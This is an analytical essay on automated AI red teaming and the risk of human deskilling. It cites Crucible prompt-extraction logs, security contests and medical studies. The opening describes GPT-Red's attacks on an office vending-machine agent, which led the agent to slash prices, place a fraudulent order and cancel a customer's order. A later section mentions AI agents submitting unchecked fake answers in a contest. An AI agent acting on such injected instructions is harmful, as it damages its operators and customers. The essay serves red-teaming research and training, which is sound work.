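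These differences probably don't account for the whole gap. GPT-Red is very likely better than most people at writing an attack once someone has specified the target, the goal and the place where the attack will appear. In another test, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. People chose three goals for the attack, and after practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three against the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

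Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. It has also had less training on images, long conversations and attempts to get forbidden content. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about who is better at choosing which harms to look for, and no evidence about who is better at judging a clean result.

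### Automated attacks in the Crucible logs

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared manual attacks with attacks by programs that people had written or set running, using logs from Crucible, a practice site where people try to extract hidden text from AI systems. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges.

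The main result is that automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of cases and manual ones in 47.6%. A case is all of one user's work on one challenge, and it counts as a success if the user ever solved the challenge. Only about 2% of single attempts worked. The number of manual cases below is calculated from the number of users who tried each challenge.

| How the user worked on the challenge | Cases | Solved |
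|---|---|---|
| Only with a program | 160 | 76.9% |
| Partly with a program, partly by hand | 187 | 63.1% |
| With any automation (the two rows above) | 347 | 69.5% |
| Only by hand | About 6,280 | 47.6% |

The programs' main advantage may have been persistence. An automated session averaged 472.5 attempts and a manual one 8.0. If every attempt had a 2% chance of success, 8 attempts would produce at least one success 15% of the time, while 472 would almost always do so. One program failed 613 times before it solved a challenge, and few people would have kept going that long. Persistence helps find faults, but it doesn't show that the programs chose better attacks.

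The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation makes the comparison harder to interpret. They first labeled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and most of those with 10 or fewer as manual, then used a statistical classifier and AI models to label the rest. Someone who gave up after three tries would normally count as a manual failure, and someone who succeeded on the third try as a manual success, so the labels could bias the comparison in either direction. When a user combined manual and automated attempts, the case counted as automated even if the successful attempt was manual.

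Users also chose whether to work by hand or automate their attacks. People who can write an attack program may already be better red teamers, which would make automation look more useful than it is. But people have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so automation may have faced harder challenges. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge this second bias, which also helps explain why successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes and successful automated users took 11.6.

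Attacks on Crucible were easy to automate because it confirmed each success with a cryptographic token, so nobody had to judge whether an attack had worked. In ordinary red teaming, a grader that wrongly accepts 1% of failures would add four or five false successes to an automated session of average length. Judgment about results therefore matters more as machines make more attempts.

### Security teams with AI agents

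A larger contest compared people who used AI agents with people who didn't, but it tested ordinary computer security rather than AI red teaming. Hack The Box, the training company that ran the contest, published the figures in its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*. Help Net Security covered the results in March 2026 in *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*.

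In November 2025, teams had 72 hours to work on 36 challenges. Of the 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision and attempted a challenge, 87 (about 73%) solved at least one, compared with 441 of the 958 human-only teams (46%). Hack The Box reports that the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but 1.69 times among the top 5%.

The figure of 3.2 depends on how the company averaged. For each of the 36 challenges, it divided the AI-assisted teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate, then averaged the ratios. Suppose there were only two challenges. AI-assisted teams solve one 50% of the time and human-only teams 40%, a ratio of 1.25. On the other, the rates are 2% and 0.4%, a ratio of 5. The average ratio is about 3.1, but the AI-assisted teams' overall solve rate is only about 1.3 times as high. Among teams that solved at least one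 challenge, the company reports overall rates of 27% for AI-assisted teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

The best of the 958 human-only teams solved all 36 challenges, and the best of the 120 AI-assisted teams solved 32. Teams therefore didn't need AI assistance to win, but this doesn't mean that human-only teams were better in general, because the best of 958 teams would probably beat the best of 120 even if the two groups were equally good.

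Teams chose whether to use AI, so the AI-assisted ones may have been more skilled or more motivated. Skilled teams do use these tools. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 17 of the top 25 teams at a 2026 contest had AI agents, though Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents caused their high rankings.

The results on the easiest challenges are the most worrying for training. AI-assisted teams solved 42.6% of the "very easy" challenges, compared with 19.1% for human-only teams. Hack The Box warns that if AI systems do the simple work on which beginners used to learn, fewer people will become experts later, a problem it calls the "missing middle". The worry is reasonable, although the company sells training and so benefits from it.

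### What happens to skill when practice disappears

*Ontological deskilling*, a paper about medicine, summarizes one account of how people lose skills to automation. When a machine takes over a task, people have fewer opportunities to repeat it, correct their mistakes and consolidate what they learned. A person who watches the machine do it may get little of this practice.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centers introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts how Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without the system in the three months before the centers adopted it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier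 procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The result suggests that doctors can quickly come to rely on AI help. But the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. For example, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. In a comment republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have missed more because they were busier. The Hospitalist reports that the centers randomly assigned the later procedures to be done with or without AI. This makes the two later groups comparable with each other, but not with the earlier patients.

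A newer Norwegian trial found no clear loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimeters or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
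| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the third in either group, so the doctors had neither lost skill nor clearly learned from the system.

The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study. Its 95% interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall of roughly five percentage points. The less experienced doctors were gaining ordinary experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The Polish study also measured doctors while they were still using AI with other patients, whereas the Norwegian trial measured them after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues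 suggest that any loss may be temporary. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors maintained their unassisted detection rates after AI was introduced.

Laboratory experiments have found quicker effects on simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that gave answers on request. After the researchers removed the assistant without warning, people who had used it did worse on the next three problems than the others and were less persistent. The experiment was randomized, so it is good evidence of a short-term effect, but it doesn't show that an experienced red teamer would lose a skill built up over years.

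Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and those who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. However, people chose when to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. Predictions based on people's scores with AI also overestimated how well they would do without it, which matters to managers.

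The closest evidence to red teaming comes from picoCTF, a security competition run by Carnegie Mellon University. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) studied people who had competed more than once. Of those who returned before AI tools became widely available, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with only 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023. This difference may not mean that the later group learned less, since a competitor can become more skilled and still fall in rank if others improve faster. The later group was also much larger and probably less specialized, and the organizers couldn't see who had used AI.

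The competition does show that scores have become a poor measure of unaided skill. In 2026, the top 50 teams tied because they all solved everything. Some participants let AI agents submit unchecked answers. The agents had found fake answers online, and a few participants then asked the organizers to have the websites taken down.

### The case for automation

Automation could also give testers much more to learn from. If 0.5% of attempts make a model fail, a red teamer who makes 200 attempts will see one failure on average, while a machine that makes 20,000 will produce 100, along with thousands of near-misses. Specialists could judge a selection of these, and trainees could practice on them within days of a new model's arrival. Hack The Box likewise recommends using AI to show security analysts more varied cases, faster.

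A red team can also use a machine instead of a second team to estimate what a person missed. If a red teamer searches alone for two days and a machine then finds 40 faults, only 4 of which the red teamer had found, their estimated hit rate is 10% and they have 36 specific misses to study. Few human red teams could provide that much feedback after every engagement.

This only works if the red teamer searches before reading the machine's results. Someone who reads them first gets the same 40 cases but never finds out which ones they would have missed. The Norwegian trial may show the same problem, since the system pointed out growths to less experienced doctors for months without any clear lasting benefit.

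Machines also miss some kinds of failure. A trainee who learns only from GPT-Red's attacks may become very good at recognizing hidden instructions in emails and web pages, but no better at noticing when a model encourages a lonely user to stop seeing friends. A team would need to add cases from users, specialists and other red teamers.

### Keeping skills in use

Nobody has tested how best to preserve AI testers' skills, but the evidence suggests some modest changes to how they work. For example, a team could spend the first day or two of each engagement searching without AI, then run the AI search and compare the results. The developer would lose little, because testers would still use the best tools available.

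Trainees could do some of the easy work by hand even when a machine would do it faster. They could also take a sample of the machine's attacks and explain why each one worked and whether the output would really cause harm. The sample should include false successes, so that trainees can't just defend whatever the machine reported. Kearns and colleagues recommend similar exercises for security students, including written or spoken explanations and analysis of wrong answers. They also think competitions between people should increasingly take place in classrooms and clubs, where participants can see how others work.

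Because cues expire, a team could record the date, model and success rate each time it uses a tactic. When a new model arrives, testers would try a few old tactics to see which still work, then spend most of their time on new ones. Testers who practice on several developers' models would be less likely to mistake one model's quirk for a general rule.

Teams should also regularly test how well people work without AI help, using new cases with known answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 70%, a team needs about 290 faulty cases in each round. Ten testers could judge 29 each, so a team can detect a decline in its members' average skill long before it can detect one in any individual.

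Some skills may not be worth practicing unassisted. If machines become reliably better at making hundreds of small changes to an attack, a red teamer loses little by getting slower at doing so by hand. Losing the ability to recognize a false success would be more serious, because the team would have no way to notice when the machine was wrong. Unassisted practice should therefore focus first on the judgments that people still use to direct and check the machine.
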